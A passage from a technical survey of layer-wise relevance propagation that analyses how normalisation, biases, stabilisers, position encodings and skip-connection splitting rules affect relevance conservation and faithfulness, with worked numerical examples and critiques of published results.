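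NRM's main benefit is that it defines quantities ordinary heatmaps lack. In the digit classifier, the joint relevance of pairs of neurons in two hidden layers had a correlation of 0.947 with the effect of removing both neurons, after subtracting their separate effects. The sum of the two neurons' separate LRP scores had a correlation of 0.457. This is good evidence for measuring interactions through walks, but it is little evidence about whether normalisation can replace tuning, because LRP-0 conserves relevance on its own and the experiment didn't vary the rule.

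#### The recurrent network

One experiment does test normalisation. Xiong and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward, on sequences of 100 steps. Every step was identical except step 80, which had one of two values and determined the label. The network classified every sequence correctly, so step 80 should have by far the highest relevance. LRP with normalisation identified step 80, but without normalisation, relevance exploded toward the beginning of the sequence.

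The αβ rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0 multiplies relevance by 1.5 each time it passes back through the hidden state. Relevance for the first steps passes through the hidden state about 80 more times than relevance for step 80, so it is multiplied by an extra factor of 1.5⁸⁰, or about 10¹⁴. Inputs to a recurrent network enter at different steps, so their relevance is multiplied by different powers of 1.5. The factor would be harmless if all relevance passed through the same number of steps.

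The experiment shows convincingly why conservation matters when inputs enter at different depths. But its unnormalised rule breaks the usual requirement that α − β = 1. Dividing the rule's shares by their total of 1.5 gives α1β0, a standard rule under which relevance would not have exploded. Normalisation corrected a badly set parameter here, and choosing a rule that conserves relevance would have done the same.

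### Normalising across generated sentences

A similar question comes up when a language model writes an answer in several steps and each sentence draws on earlier ones. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose CAGE, which traces the answer back to the prompt through the sentences in between. CAGE can use any attribution method that scores how much each earlier sentence influenced a later one. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. It then multiplies the influences along each path back to the prompt and adds up the products for all the paths.

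Each generated sentence corresponds to a neuron here and has its own divisor, so the normalisation can change the ranking. It also discards the overall size of the influences. Raw influences of [0.01, 0.03] and [1, 3] both become [0.25, 0.75], so a sentence the model would have written regardless of the context looks as dependent on it as any other.

Walker and Ewetz tested the normalisation in an ablation study on 100 multi-step reasoning questions. They compared the full method with a version that only removed negative scores and one that used the raw scores. The table shows the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for two sizes of the language model Qwen 3. The base method is either perturbation, which deletes sentences and measures the drop in probability, or attention weights multiplied by Integrated Gradients.

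| Model and base method | Full normalisation | Negative scores removed only | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, perturbation | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| 14B, perturbation | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |
| 8B, attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |

Normalisation clearly helped with the perturbation scores. On the larger model, it accounted for nearly all of CAGE's benefit, since attributing the answer directly to the prompt already gave 0.179. With attention × Integrated Gradients, it made almost no difference. The version without it was better by 0.005 on the 8B model, and both versions scored 0.332 on the 14B model. The 8B difference is small compared with the variation between questions, so normalisation had no detectable effect with this base method. Walker and Ewetz write that relaxing either constraint "consistently degrades performance", but these results don't support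 that claim.

In a task where the model repeated facts from a list, unnormalised influences grew as CAGE multiplied them along the paths, until a sentence that was not part of the explained output appeared to be the only important one. Perturbation scores are changes in log-probability and have no fixed scale, so they need some correction before they are multiplied. Making each row sum to 1 is the simplest choice, but the study didn't compare it with others, such as dividing all rows by the same number.

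### What remains to be chosen

| Method | What the network supplies | What a person still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | The balance of positive and negative contributions in each neuron | How to restore the total, and which neurons take part |
| absLRP | Each neuron's absolute output | To ignore negative contributions; the starting values 1 and −1/N; ε |
| Relative LRP | The numbers of inputs and connections | Signed or absolute ranking; channels or whole pixels; the rescaling at skip connections |
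| Lifted γ | A correction to the scale of γ | The value of lifted γ, and the layers that use it |
| NRM | The total for each neuron and for the output | The propagation rule and its parameters; how to share relevance between a gate and the signal it controls |
| CAGE | The total influence on each generated sentence | The base method; what to do with negative scores; sentences or single tokens |

Some of these choices are parameters with a fixed value. The starting relevance of −1/N in absLRP could just as well be −2/N, and it could be tuned in the same way as γ. Other choices are structural, such as ignoring negative contributions, and often have a larger effect than a moderate change in a parameter.

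One advantage of a fixed formula over a tuned rule is that users can't adjust it to the metric they report. But its designers may have tried several denominators and published the one that scored best, and readers can't tell how many they rejected. The safest evidence for such a formula therefore comes from networks and tests that weren't used to design it.

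## Relevance lost to biases, stabilisers and position encodings

Rescaling the final scores to sum to the output hides the amount of relevance that biases and stabilisers absorbed during backward propagation. In transformers, some relevance also belongs to the position encodings, which represent each token's position in the sequence.

### How much a stabiliser or a bias takes

Because of the stabiliser in its denominator, LRP-ε passes on only the fraction |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε) of neuron j's relevance. For a whole layer, the loss is

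L_ε = Σ_j ε / (|z_j| + ε) · R_j

With ε = 1 in the hidden layer of the worked example, the scores halve from [−3, 5] to [−1.5, 2.5], so half of the output of 2 is unassigned.

Published values of ε differ widely. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses 0.001, while *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses 1 in the classification layer. For a neuron with a total of 1, the smaller value absorbs 0.1% of the relevance and the larger one 50%. Losses also compound with depth, so if every neuron loses 1%, about 61% remains after 50 layers.

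Unequal losses can change the ranking of inputs. Suppose one neuron receives 4 from input 1 and −3 from input 2, another receives 3 from input 3, and the output adds the two neurons. LRP-0 gives the inputs scores of [4, −3, 3]. With ε = 1 at both neurons, the first passes back half of its relevance and the second three quarters, so the scores become [2, −1.5, 2.25] and input 3 overtakes input 1. This may be what the user wants, since the contributions to the first neuron largely cancel.

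Losses of opposite sign can also cancel. With ε = 1, a neuron with relevance 2 and total 3 loses 0.5, and a neuron with relevance −1 and total 1 loses −0.5, so relevance sums to 1 both before and after the layer. Replacing R_j with |R_j| in the formula prevents this cancellation.

For a neuron with a bias, let z_j include b_j. All the biases in a layer together take

L_b = Σ_j b_j / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

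*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* describes the bias as an extra neuron with a constant value of 1. This neuron receives relevance like any other but has no connections to a lower layer, so it can't pass the relevance on.

A stabiliser's share of a neuron's relevance always lies between 0 and 1, but a bias's share can be negative or exceed 1. If the second hidden neuron of the worked example has a bias of −0.5, its activation falls to 0.5 and the output falls to 1.5. LRP-0 still assigns the inputs [−3, 5], which sum to 2, and assigns the bias −0.5. The inputs therefore receive 0.5 more relevance than the output had, so the relevance "lost" to a bias can be negative.

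On a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives each bias its value multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that bias. The reasoning is the same as for inputs, and together they account for the whole output:

f(x) = Σ_i x_i ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j ∂f/∂b_j

Under LRP-0, the input scores equal gradient × input regardless of how much relevance the biases absorb. A large bias share therefore means that much of the output's value comes from constants learned in training, not that LRP-0 has damaged the input ranking.

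### Four ways to handle unassigned relevance

A user can leave the lost relevance unassigned and report it, spread it over the inputs, rescale the scores to cover it, or assign it to a separate destination. The table applies these options to the worked example with a bias of 1 in the second hidden neuron, which makes the output 3. Rescaling appears twice because its result depends on where it is applied.

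| Option | Input 1 | Input 2 | Bias or unassigned | Can it change the ranking of inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unassigned and report | −3 | 5 | 1 | No |
| Give the bias its own score | −3 | 5 | 1 | No |
| Spread evenly over the final scores | −2.5 | 5.5 | 0 | Only a ranking by absolute size |
| Rescale the final scores | −4.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Only if the factor is negative |
| Rescale within each neuron | −8 | 11 | 0 | Yes |

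Adding the same amount to every final score preserves their order but can change their signs. With a bias of 8 at the output instead, the scores become [1, 9], and input 1 appears to support a prediction it counted against. Bach and colleagues spread the bias evenly across the inputs in one of their first examples, a single-layer linear classifier.

Spreading a bias's relevance evenly is riskier in a hidden layer. At the input (1, 0.9), the hidden neurons have activations of 1.1 and 0.4, and LRP-0 gives input scores of [−3, 4.5]. If the output has a bias of 2 and each hidden neuron gets half, their relevance rises to 2.1 and 1.4. The second neuron now has 3.5 times its original relevance. Because the inputs make large, opposing contributions to it, their scores become [−13.7, 17.2].

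The normalised relevance measure rescales the final scores at the output. This rescaling reverses the ranking if the inputs' total and the output have opposite signs, for example when the inputs sum to −1 and biases raise the output to 2.

When software omits the bias from the denominator, it rescales relevance within each neuron. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) ignores biases in the backward pass so that the relevance of a brain scan sums to the output. Omitting the bias can change the ranking of inputs even when no contributions conflict. Suppose input 1 contributes 3 to one neuron, input 2 contributes 2 to another, and the second neuron also has a bias of 2. The output is the sum of the two neurons, 7. Removing input 1 lowers it by 3 and removing input 2 lowers it by 2, which matches the LRP-0 scores of [3, 2]. Without the bias in the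 denominator, the scores are [3, 4].

Leaving the bias out of the denominator can also reverse the signs of the relevance scores. For example, a neuron with contributions of −5 and 4.5 and a bias of 1 has an activation of 0.5, but the contributions alone sum to −0.5. If the neuron's relevance is also 0.5, using −0.5 as the denominator gives the inhibiting input a score of 5 and the supporting input a score of −4.5.

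Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, apply propagation rules to elementary operations instead of whole layers, so adding a bias becomes a separate step. They propose dividing relevance between the two terms of an addition in proportion to their absolute values. For the bias of −0.5 above and contributions with a total of 1, the bias would take a third of the neuron's relevance and the inputs two thirds. The shares stay between 0 and 1, but the bias gets positive relevance even though it lowers the activation. If the weighted sum still uses LRP-0, the input scores change from [−3, 5] to [0.33, 1].

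Their software had an ABPC of 1.77 on VGG, compared with 1.69 for an existing LRP library. The two programs differ in more than how they handle additions, so we can't tell from this result whether the absolute split helps.

Leaving the bias's share of relevance unassigned is the safest option for someone who only needs to rank the inputs. It requires no assumption about which input should receive that share, and reporting the unassigned amount lets readers judge how much of the output the inputs account for.

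### Plotting summed relevance against the output

The usual way to check conservation is to compute attributions for many examples and plot each example's total relevance against the model's output. If conservation is exact, every point lies on the diagonal.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, used this check to adapt LRP to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that reads a sequence while updating an internal state. They started with gradient × input and calculated how much each component violated conservation. One is the activation function SiLU, y = x · σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. Its gap is

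R(x) − R(y) = ∂f/∂y · σ′(x) · x²

At x = 1 and with ∂f/∂y = 1, relevance grows from 0.73 to 0.93 as it passes back through SiLU, even though no bias or stabiliser is involved. It grows because SiLU's output isn't proportional to its input. Treating σ(x) as a constant removes the gap.

Mamba also computes the parameters of its state update from the input, and MambaLRP treats these parameters as constants too. The third problem arises at the gate, which multiplies two signals that both depend on the input. Gradient × input assigns the full relevance of the product to each signal, which doubles the total. MambaLRP assigns half to each.

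Rezaei Jafari and colleagues plotted total relevance against model output for a 130-million-parameter language model on film reviews and a vision model on ImageNet. If relevance is fully conserved, the two are equal and the points lie on the diagonal. Gradient × input strayed far from the diagonal, while MambaLRP came much closer. The researchers attribute MambaLRP's remaining gap to biases in the linear and convolutional layers.

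A similar check exists for BiLRP, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed to explain why a network rates two inputs as similar. It scores every pair of features, one from each input. The similarity is a sum of products, Σ_m φ_m(x) φ_m(x′), where φ_m is one number in the network's internal description of an input. BiLRP distributes each φ_m over the features on both sides and multiplies the results, so the total relevance is

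Σ_m (Σ_i R_im) (Σ_i′ R_i′m)

If a ReLU network has no biases, the brackets equal φ_m(x) and φ_m(x′), and the total matches the similarity. Losses also multiply, so if each side keeps 90% of its relevance, the pairs keep only 81%.

In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) made three such plots for SBERT, a transformer that compares sentences, using 300 samples. For the counterpart of gradient × input, summed relevance had no visible relation to the network's output. For BiLRP, the relationship was linear but still off the diagonal. The third plot repeated BiLRP with all biases set to zero, and they conclude that biases explain the remaining difference.

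The third plot is a good test of the software because, with zero biases and a negligible ε, any remaining gap must come from a rule that fails to conserve relevance or from a programming error. It doesn't repair the explanation of the original network, since removing the biases produces a different network.

Attributions can be wrong even when every point lies exactly on the plot's diagonal. Losses with opposite signs can cancel, and dividing the output equally among all inputs also puts every point on the diagonal. It is more informative to record the loss at each layer and list biases and stabilisers separately, since lowering ε reduces only the stabilisers' share.

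### Position encodings as a destination

A transformer needs position encodings because its attention mechanism would otherwise treat a text as an unordered set of tokens. Some models add a position vector P_i to the embedding E_i, the vector that represents token i. Others, such as the LLaMA language models, use rotary encodings, which rotate the queries and keys (the vectors that attention compares) by an angle that depends on position.

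Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP rules for transformers gave no relevance to these encodings. When a model adds the position vector to the embedding, the first transformer block receives z_i = E_i + P_i, but the usual attribution reports only the part that belongs to E_i. Their method, PA-LRP, also calculates the other part, separately for each component of the vectors:

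R(P_i) = P_i / (E_i + P_i + ε) · R(z_i)

In DeiT, a family of vision transformers, position accounted for 16.75% of total relevance in the Tiny model, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base. For rotary encodings, PA-LRP assigns half the relevance of the rotated queries and half the relevance of the rotated keys to the rotation, and collects this relevance separately in each layer.

To produce the final map, PA-LRP drops negative values and adds the positive positional relevance from all layers to the positive relevance of the token at that position. Dropping the negative values breaks conservation again. For example, if E_i is 3, P_i is −1 and z_i has relevance 2, then E_i and P_i receive 3 and −1, but the final map includes only the 3.

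#### Results

Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP, whose rules PA-LRP uses for everything except position. They fine-tuned three LLaMA models to classify film reviews and used LLaMA 3 8B without fine-tuning. For their generation test, the table shows the error between the original output and the output on partial text (lower is better). "Position only" excludes the relevance of token content.

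| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| LLaMA 2 7B with compressed weights, film reviews | 11.348 | 10.730 | 10.137 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, multiple-choice questions | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, next-token prediction | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |

PA-LRP beat AttnLRP in every row. The paper reports a 51.41% improvement for Tiny-LLaMA, but that figure matches the position-only version; the full method's improvement is 39%. In the pruning test, however, PA-LRP was slightly worse than AttnLRP on Tiny-LLaMA, with an error of 4.082 against 4.030.

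When the least relevant patches were removed first on DeiT, PA-LRP did better than AttnLRP at all three model sizes, by an average of 3.97 points for the predicted class. When the most relevant patches were removed first, AttnLRP did better in three of six comparisons. The positional part seems to help more reliably with identifying unimportant patches than with finding the most important ones.

#### What the results can be credited to

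PA-LRP's improvement on the LLaMA models can't come from better conservation, because the paper's proof for rotary encodings assumes that earlier rules already conserve relevance by sending all of it to the tokens. PA-LRP sends part of that relevance to position, then adds it back to the token map, distributed differently.

An ablation study suggests that PA-LRP's results depend on how it combines the layers. Without the separate positional destinations and their positive-only sums, the generation error on LLaMA 2 7B rose from 6.521 to 7.124, still better than AttnLRP's 7.629. But the pruning error rose from 6.325 to 7.158, worse than AttnLRP's 6.548. Much of the benefit therefore depends on a step that discards negative relevance. The comparison doesn't include a version of AttnLRP that also discards negative relevance, so we can't separate the effect of this step from the effect of including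 position.

Masking tests normally replace a token's content but keep its position encoding, so they don't directly measure the positional part. Bakish and colleagues also give a theoretical example in which the output depends on position but earlier rules assign zero to every token. Zero is a reasonable score for token content that has no effect. The example also omits the softmax that makes attention weights sum to 1. With the softmax, every position would give the same output, so position would have no effect either.

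A positional score is still useful for checking whether a model relies on word order or on the location of an object, especially when it is kept separate from the token scores.

### Does better conservation mean better faithfulness?

Conservation doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and scores that violate conservation can still rank features well. Repairing a violation may still make attributions more faithful in most cases, and this claim is worth testing.

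The best evidence for it comes from *MambaLRP*, in which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left out each of their three repairs in turn and measured the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves (higher is better).

| Repair left out | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| State update | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Every repair helped, and the one for the state update helped a great deal. Plain gradient × input scored only 0.078 and −0.018. Results for BiLRP also support the claim. Vasileiou and Eberle trained a model to count matching nouns in two sentences, so they knew which pairs of words should matter. BiLRP's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct pairs, compared with 0.62 for the counterpart of gradient × input.

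However, each repair changes how relevance is distributed as well as its total. Separating these effects requires comparing rules that all conserve relevance, and *MambaLRP* does this for the gate. The alternative to giving each signal half the relevance is to treat the gate as a constant and send all the relevance to the other signal. This also conserves relevance, but it scored only 1.577 on film reviews and 3.592 on ImageNet. Leaving the gate unrepaired, which doubles relevance, scored higher on both, so in this case it was more faithful than a rule that conserves relevance.

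LRP-0 and LRP-γ both conserve relevance apart from biases, yet the eight combinations that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried in the vision model's linear and convolutional layers scored between 4.196 and 4.715.

#### Conserving rules that disagree

Conservation doesn't determine how much relevance each factor receives, even in a simple product. Suppose an output is a · b · c and a rule splits relevance equally between the two factors of each multiplication. If the network computes a · b first, then a, b and c receive 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 of the relevance. If it computes b · c first, they receive 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both sets of shares add up to 1, as conservation requires, and the output is the same in either order.

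*Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in networks that represent data in curved space, which suits tree-like hierarchies. This space has two common coordinate systems, and a network can compute exactly the same function in either. Converting between them multiplies a vector x by a number α that depends only on the length of x.

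They compare two conserving rules for such a multiplication. LRP-radial-all passes each coordinate's relevance back unchanged and gives α nothing. LRP-half gives half to the coordinates and half to α, then divides α's half among the coordinates in proportion to their squares:

R_i = ½ R′_i + ½ · x_i² / ‖x‖² · Σ_k R′_k

Here R′ is the relevance that arrives from above. For x = (1/4, 1/4) and R′ = (1, 0), one multiplication gives (3/4, 1/4). Computing the same result through the other coordinate system takes two multiplications and gives (5/8, 3/8). LRP-radial-all gives (1, 0) in both cases.

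The difference can also change the ranking of the inputs. In another of their examples, with three inputs, LRP-half gives [0.135, 0.068, 0.008] on the direct route and [0.098, 0.101, 0.011] on the other. The most relevant input changes from the first to the second, although the function, the input and the total relevance are the same. A plot of summed relevance against output would therefore look the same for both explanations.

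Xiong and colleagues tested both rules on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and recordings from electrodes inside the brain. The table shows the average drop in the predicted class's probability when the top-ranked features are removed (higher is better) and when only those features are kept (lower is better).

| Method | Digits, removed | Digits, kept | Photographs, removed | Photographs, kept |
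|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-radial-all | 0.670 | −0.003 | 0.637 | 0.277 |
| LRP-half | 0.562 | 0.063 | 0.588 | 0.505 |
| Gradient × input | 0.410 | 0.202 | 0.703 | 0.547 |
| Random order | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.664 | 0.663 |

LRP-radial-all did better than LRP-half on both image datasets, but the two did not clearly differ on the brain recordings. On the photographs, both conserving rules scored below a random order when the top-ranked pixels were removed, though LRP-radial-all was by far the best at finding pixels that preserve the prediction when kept.

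Assigning all the relevance to one signal therefore worked better in the hyperbolic networks, while splitting it equally worked better in Mamba. A plausible reason is that α only changes a vector's length, whereas Mamba's gate is a learned function of the input and can carry evidence of its own. Neither study tests this explanation. Conservation can rule out some candidate rules for a new kind of layer, but choosing among the rest requires judging what each signal does and running a removal test on that network.

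## Splitting relevance at skip connections

At a skip connection, the next layer receives y = x + g(x), where x is the block's input and g(x) is its output. The network uses x in both the shortcut and the block, and the relevance that comes back along these two paths is summed at the start of the block, as *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes for ResNets. At the addition that produces y, a rule has to divide the relevance of y between the shortcut and the block, and conservation doesn't determine the split.

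Suppose x = 5 and g = −4, so y = 1, and y has relevance 1:

| Split | Shortcut | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 5 | −4 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| By absolute size | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| Block only | 0 | 1 |

Every row sums to 1. The proportional split is LRP-0 applied to an addition, since each path's share is its value divided by y. Lee and Millan Arias propose the split by absolute size for additions in general, including the addition of a bias.

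The choice of split matters because blocks mix features. If x were the network's only feature, the block would pass its share back to x as well, and the choice wouldn't matter. Suppose instead that the block computes its −4 from a second feature with value 2 and weight −2. The shortcut returns relevance to the first feature and the block returns it to the second, so the two columns are the scores of two different features. Setting the first feature to zero lowers y by 5, and setting the second to zero raises y by 4. Only the proportional split, [5, −4], matches these effects. The other three splits give the second feature positive relevance although it lowered y.

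This match holds for any numbers because addition is linear. Any reason to split the relevance differently has to come from the rest of the network, where large scores of opposite sign can build up over many layers and cause noise or overflow. Sending all the relevance through the block also has the weakness that the block receives all of it even when it outputs zero and y is just a copy of x.

### When the two paths nearly cancel

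The proportional split divides by y, which is small when the block's output cancels most of the shortcut's value, x. In the table, x stays at 5 while the block's output becomes more negative. The table compares the results when the relevance at y is fixed at 1 and when it equals y.

| g | y | Shares if y has relevance 1 | Shares if the relevance equals y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 5 and −4 | 5 and −4 |
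| −4.9 | 0.1 | 50 and −49 | 5 and −4.9 |
| −4.99 | 0.01 | 500 and −499 | 5 and −4.99 |

If the relevance of y were fixed, its shares would grow without limit as y approached zero. However, LRP-0, LRP-γ and the αβ rule all multiply by a neuron's activation when they pass relevance to it, so the relevance of y is y times a coefficient. This factor of y cancels the division by y, as it did for hidden neurons under LRP-0. The shares therefore stay bounded as y shrinks, although they still have opposite signs and are much larger than y.

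The explosion happens when a rule closer to the output gives y relevance regardless of how large y is. The flat and w² rules do this, and so does an equal split at the next addition, which gives y half the relevance even if y is almost zero. Mixing equal and proportional splits in one network is therefore riskier than using proportional splits throughout.

A stabiliser limits the damage by absorbing some of the relevance. It shrinks the relevance on both paths by the same factor, so their ratio at this addition stays the same, but additions with a small y lose influence relative to the others.

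#### Negative totals inside a ResNet block

In a standard ResNet, the ReLU comes after the addition, so the block's last convolution can have negative outputs that still receive relevance. This can't happen in VGG, where a ReLU directly follows each convolution and sets negative outputs to zero. Relevance on negative outputs is a problem for two common rules.

LRP-γ can turn a negative total into a denominator of zero, as it can in GELU networks. If the −4 in the example consists of contributions of 16 and −20, the denominator is zero when γ = 0.25. This may be why Nyiri and Gibaru, who used γ = 0.25 in their other tests, got such poor images from LRP-γ on ResNet-50.

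Their overflow with LRP-ε may have a similar cause. Their printed formula always adds a positive ε, even when the total is negative. With ε = 0.01 and a total of −0.0101, the denominator is −0.0001, and the neuron passes back 101 times the relevance it received. Giving ε the same sign as the total avoids this.

Both problems disappear if the user treats the shortcut and the last convolution as one layer. The shortcut becomes an extra input with a weight of 1, which is the identity matrix that Hesse and colleagues describe. The contributions in the example are then 5, 16 and −20, which add up to 1. This total is positive whenever the ReLU after the addition is active, as in a plain ReLU network.

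| Rule for the combined layer | Shortcut | Positive contribution in the block | Negative contribution in the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | 16 | −20 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 | 1 | 3.2 | −3.2 |
| z+ | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0 |

The user no longer needs a separate splitting rule, because the rule for the convolution also sets the shortcut's share. That share varies between rules, from 5 to 0.24 here, so the user still has to report which rule covers the addition.

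### Equal splits over many blocks

An equal split can't make relevance explode, but its effect builds up with depth. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, each with a shortcut around it, so relevance can take 2¹⁶ = 65,536 routes through the network. Equal splits send 1/65,536 of the relevance along each route, including the one that takes every shortcut. On average, relevance passes through 8 of the 16 blocks, regardless of how much each block contributed to the output for a given image.

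If the residual branch supplied 10% of each block's output and the shortcut supplied 90%, a proportional split across 16 blocks would send 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of the relevance along the path that uses only shortcuts. An equal split would send about 12,000 times less along that path. It would therefore make a network whose blocks apply small corrections appear to transform its input thoroughly.

Users can also get an equal split unintentionally, because some LRP software passes relevance backward through the code that normally computes gradients. At an addition, that code copies the incoming value to both paths, so the shortcut and the block each receive the full relevance of 1. The total doubles at every block and can grow 65,536-fold in ResNet-50. Once rescaled, the heatmap is identical to the one from equal splits, because every route has the same weight. Plotting summed relevance against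 the output before rescaling would reveal the mistake. Some libraries avoid it by temporarily rewriting residual blocks so that the addition becomes a step with its own rule.

Recent work still uses equal splits, sometimes under another name. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) presents a model that predicts how long machinery will last. It divides the relevance at a residual addition by the number of inputs and calls this the LRP-0 rule, although LRP-0 would divide it in proportion to the inputs' values. Where one signal feeds two later parts of the network, the framework averages the relevance that comes back from them instead of adding it. This halves the total relevance at that point but affects every feature equally.

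### Splitting rules designed for ResNets

Relevance Splitting, a 2024 extension of LRP to ResNets, applies a dedicated rule at the addition where the shortcut rejoins the block. The rule divides the relevance between the shortcut and the block while keeping the total constant throughout the network. On ImageNet and Caltech-UCSD Birds, the method outperformed the baselines on the difference between insertion and deletion scores.

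absLRP and Relative LRP don't conserve relevance inside the block, so they have to deal with a mismatch between the two paths as well as with the split itself.

#### absLRP's two passes

Vukadin and colleagues apply the absLRP rule to the addition in two separate passes, one for the block and one for the shortcut. The method propagates the block's relevance back through its layers and adds it to the shortcut's relevance at the start of the block. Each path receives the positive part of its value divided by |y|. For a shortcut value x = 5 and a block output g = −4, the shortcut gets 5 and the block gets nothing, so the total grows from 1 to 5 with no negative share to offset the increase.

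If both paths are positive, the addition itself conserves relevance. With g = 4, the shortcut gets 5/9 and the block gets 4/9. But absLRP usually increases the total in every layer inside the block, while the shortcut has no layers. If each of three layers triples the total, the block returns 12 and the shortcut still returns 0.56. This raises the block's share of the relevance from 44% to 96%, and the rule doesn't correct for it.

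We don't know whether this is why absLRP lost its advantage over contrastive LRP on ResNet-50. The ablation study by Vukadin and colleagues covers only the vision transformer. It varies whether relevance continues from patches to pixels and which parts of attention receive it, but not the rule at the skip connection.

#### The division that remains in Relative LRP

With Relative LRP, Nyiri and Gibaru found that adding the relevance from the two paths produced visible artefacts when their magnitudes differed. For example, when a block halves the width and height of the image, the shortcut uses a 1 × 1 convolution that reads every second row and column, so it returns relevance to only one position in four. If the shortcut's scores are much larger than the block's, the resulting grid pattern dominates the map.

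Their solution is to rescale each path before adding. The factor for a path is the sum of its scores at the end of the block divided by the sum at the start:

R = R_skip · (Σ R_skip,end / Σ R_skip,start) + R_block · (Σ R_block,end / Σ R_block,start)

Each path then returns the same total it received. This fixes the kind of mismatch that absLRP leaves, but it requires dividing by a sum of positive and negative scores. If the block's scores at the start are [100, −99.9] and should sum to 1, the factor is 10 and they become [1000, −999]. If they are [99.9, −100], the factor is −10 and they become [−999, 1000], which reverses the ranking within the block. Small changes in the image could change the sign of the sum.

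The formula also doesn't specify how much relevance each path should receive at the end of the block. Nyiri and Gibaru state that a shortcut that doesn't change the image size has the same relevance at its input as at its output. If the block also starts from the full relevance at the addition, the two paths return equal totals. The method would then be an equal split apart from a factor of 2 per block, and its heatmaps would weight every route through ResNet-50 equally.

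Relative LRP did better than the αβ rules on ResNet-50 when only the highest-ranked pixels remained. The two methods differ in every layer, so we can't tell from this result whether the rescaling helped.

### Gradient × input in residual networks

Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026), in *REACH*, argue that gradient × input is a better choice than LRP-ε for residual networks. They study a network that estimates how a radio signal between vehicles changes on its way to the receiver. The network has five residual blocks and takes 5,200 input values per transmission.

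Their main objection is to how LRP-ε handles the addition at a skip connection. It divides by the sum of the two paths plus ε. When the paths cancel or the signal is very weak, the sum approaches zero and the scores depend mainly on ε. Gradient × input needs no division here, because the chain rule passes the gradient through an addition unchanged. They also object that LRP-ε has no rule for weight normalisation, which the network uses to store each weight vector as a length and a direction.

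The objection about weak signals is sound, because a fixed ε absorbs a larger share of a small total. A comparison between explanations of strong and weak signals would then partly reflect the choice of ε. Cancellation is a weaker reason to abandon LRP. Ngorima and colleagues themselves note that gradient × input equals LRP-0 in a ReLU network, so it gives the shortcut and the block the same 5 and −4 as the proportional split. Gradient × input helps numerically because it avoids calculating a ratio that would have cancelled, but it keeps the large opposing scores. Weight normalisation isn't a serious obstacle. After training, the length and the direction multiply to ordinary fixed weights, which any LRP rule can use.

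*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* makes nearly the opposite argument, which is that LRP is preferable because it preserves the total, whereas gradients can shrink or explode with depth. Gradients alone can do this, but multiplying them by the input corrects for it. If each of 16 blocks adds half of its input, so that y = 1.5x, the gradient grows to 1.5¹⁶, or about 657. The output is also about 657 times the input, so gradient × input still sums to the output. For a ReLU network, LRP-0 and gradient × input therefore differ only in implementation. The two arguments concern different explanations only when LRP uses another rule, such as LRP-γ.

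#### What the experiments test

Ngorima and colleagues selected 1,020 of the 5,200 input values by the absolute value of gradient × input and trained networks on these alone. They compared the result with other selections of the same size. The table shows the change in estimation error relative to the gradient × input selection, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB.

| Selection | Change in error (lower is better) |
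|---|---|
| Random | +2.67 dB |
| All 400 known reference values, the rest random | +0.96 dB |
| Largest input values | +8.45 dB |
| Largest gradients | −0.24 dB |

Gradient × input chose useful inputs, but the gradient alone did at least as well on this measure. None of the selections used LRP-ε or any other propagation rule, so the preference for gradient × input is based on the argument about division, not on these results.

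In residual networks, measuring relevance before the addition can lead to a different conclusion than measuring it after. Ngorima and colleagues measured the relevance of each filter at both points for several types of radio environment, which fall into two families. After the addition, the relevance patterns of the two families had a correlation of 0.996, so the network seemed to use the same filters for both. In the convolutional path before the addition, the correlation was 0.648, and 211 filters were specific to one family, compared with 15 after the addition. The shortcut carries forward what earlier blocks computed, which can hide differences in what the current block adds.

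They also removed the convolutional output of 160 of the 256 filters in each block, left the shortcuts intact, and then fine-tuned the network. Choosing filters by their relevance after the addition was the worst of four criteria, behind random choice, although the differences were small, with average losses between 0.18 and 0.49 dB. Relevance after the addition measures the sum of the two paths, but the experiment removed only the convolutional path. In the opening example, y has a relevance of 1, while the block's contribution to y has a relevance of −4. The score before the addition is therefore the better one to use for pruning or editing a block.

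### The shared stream in transformers

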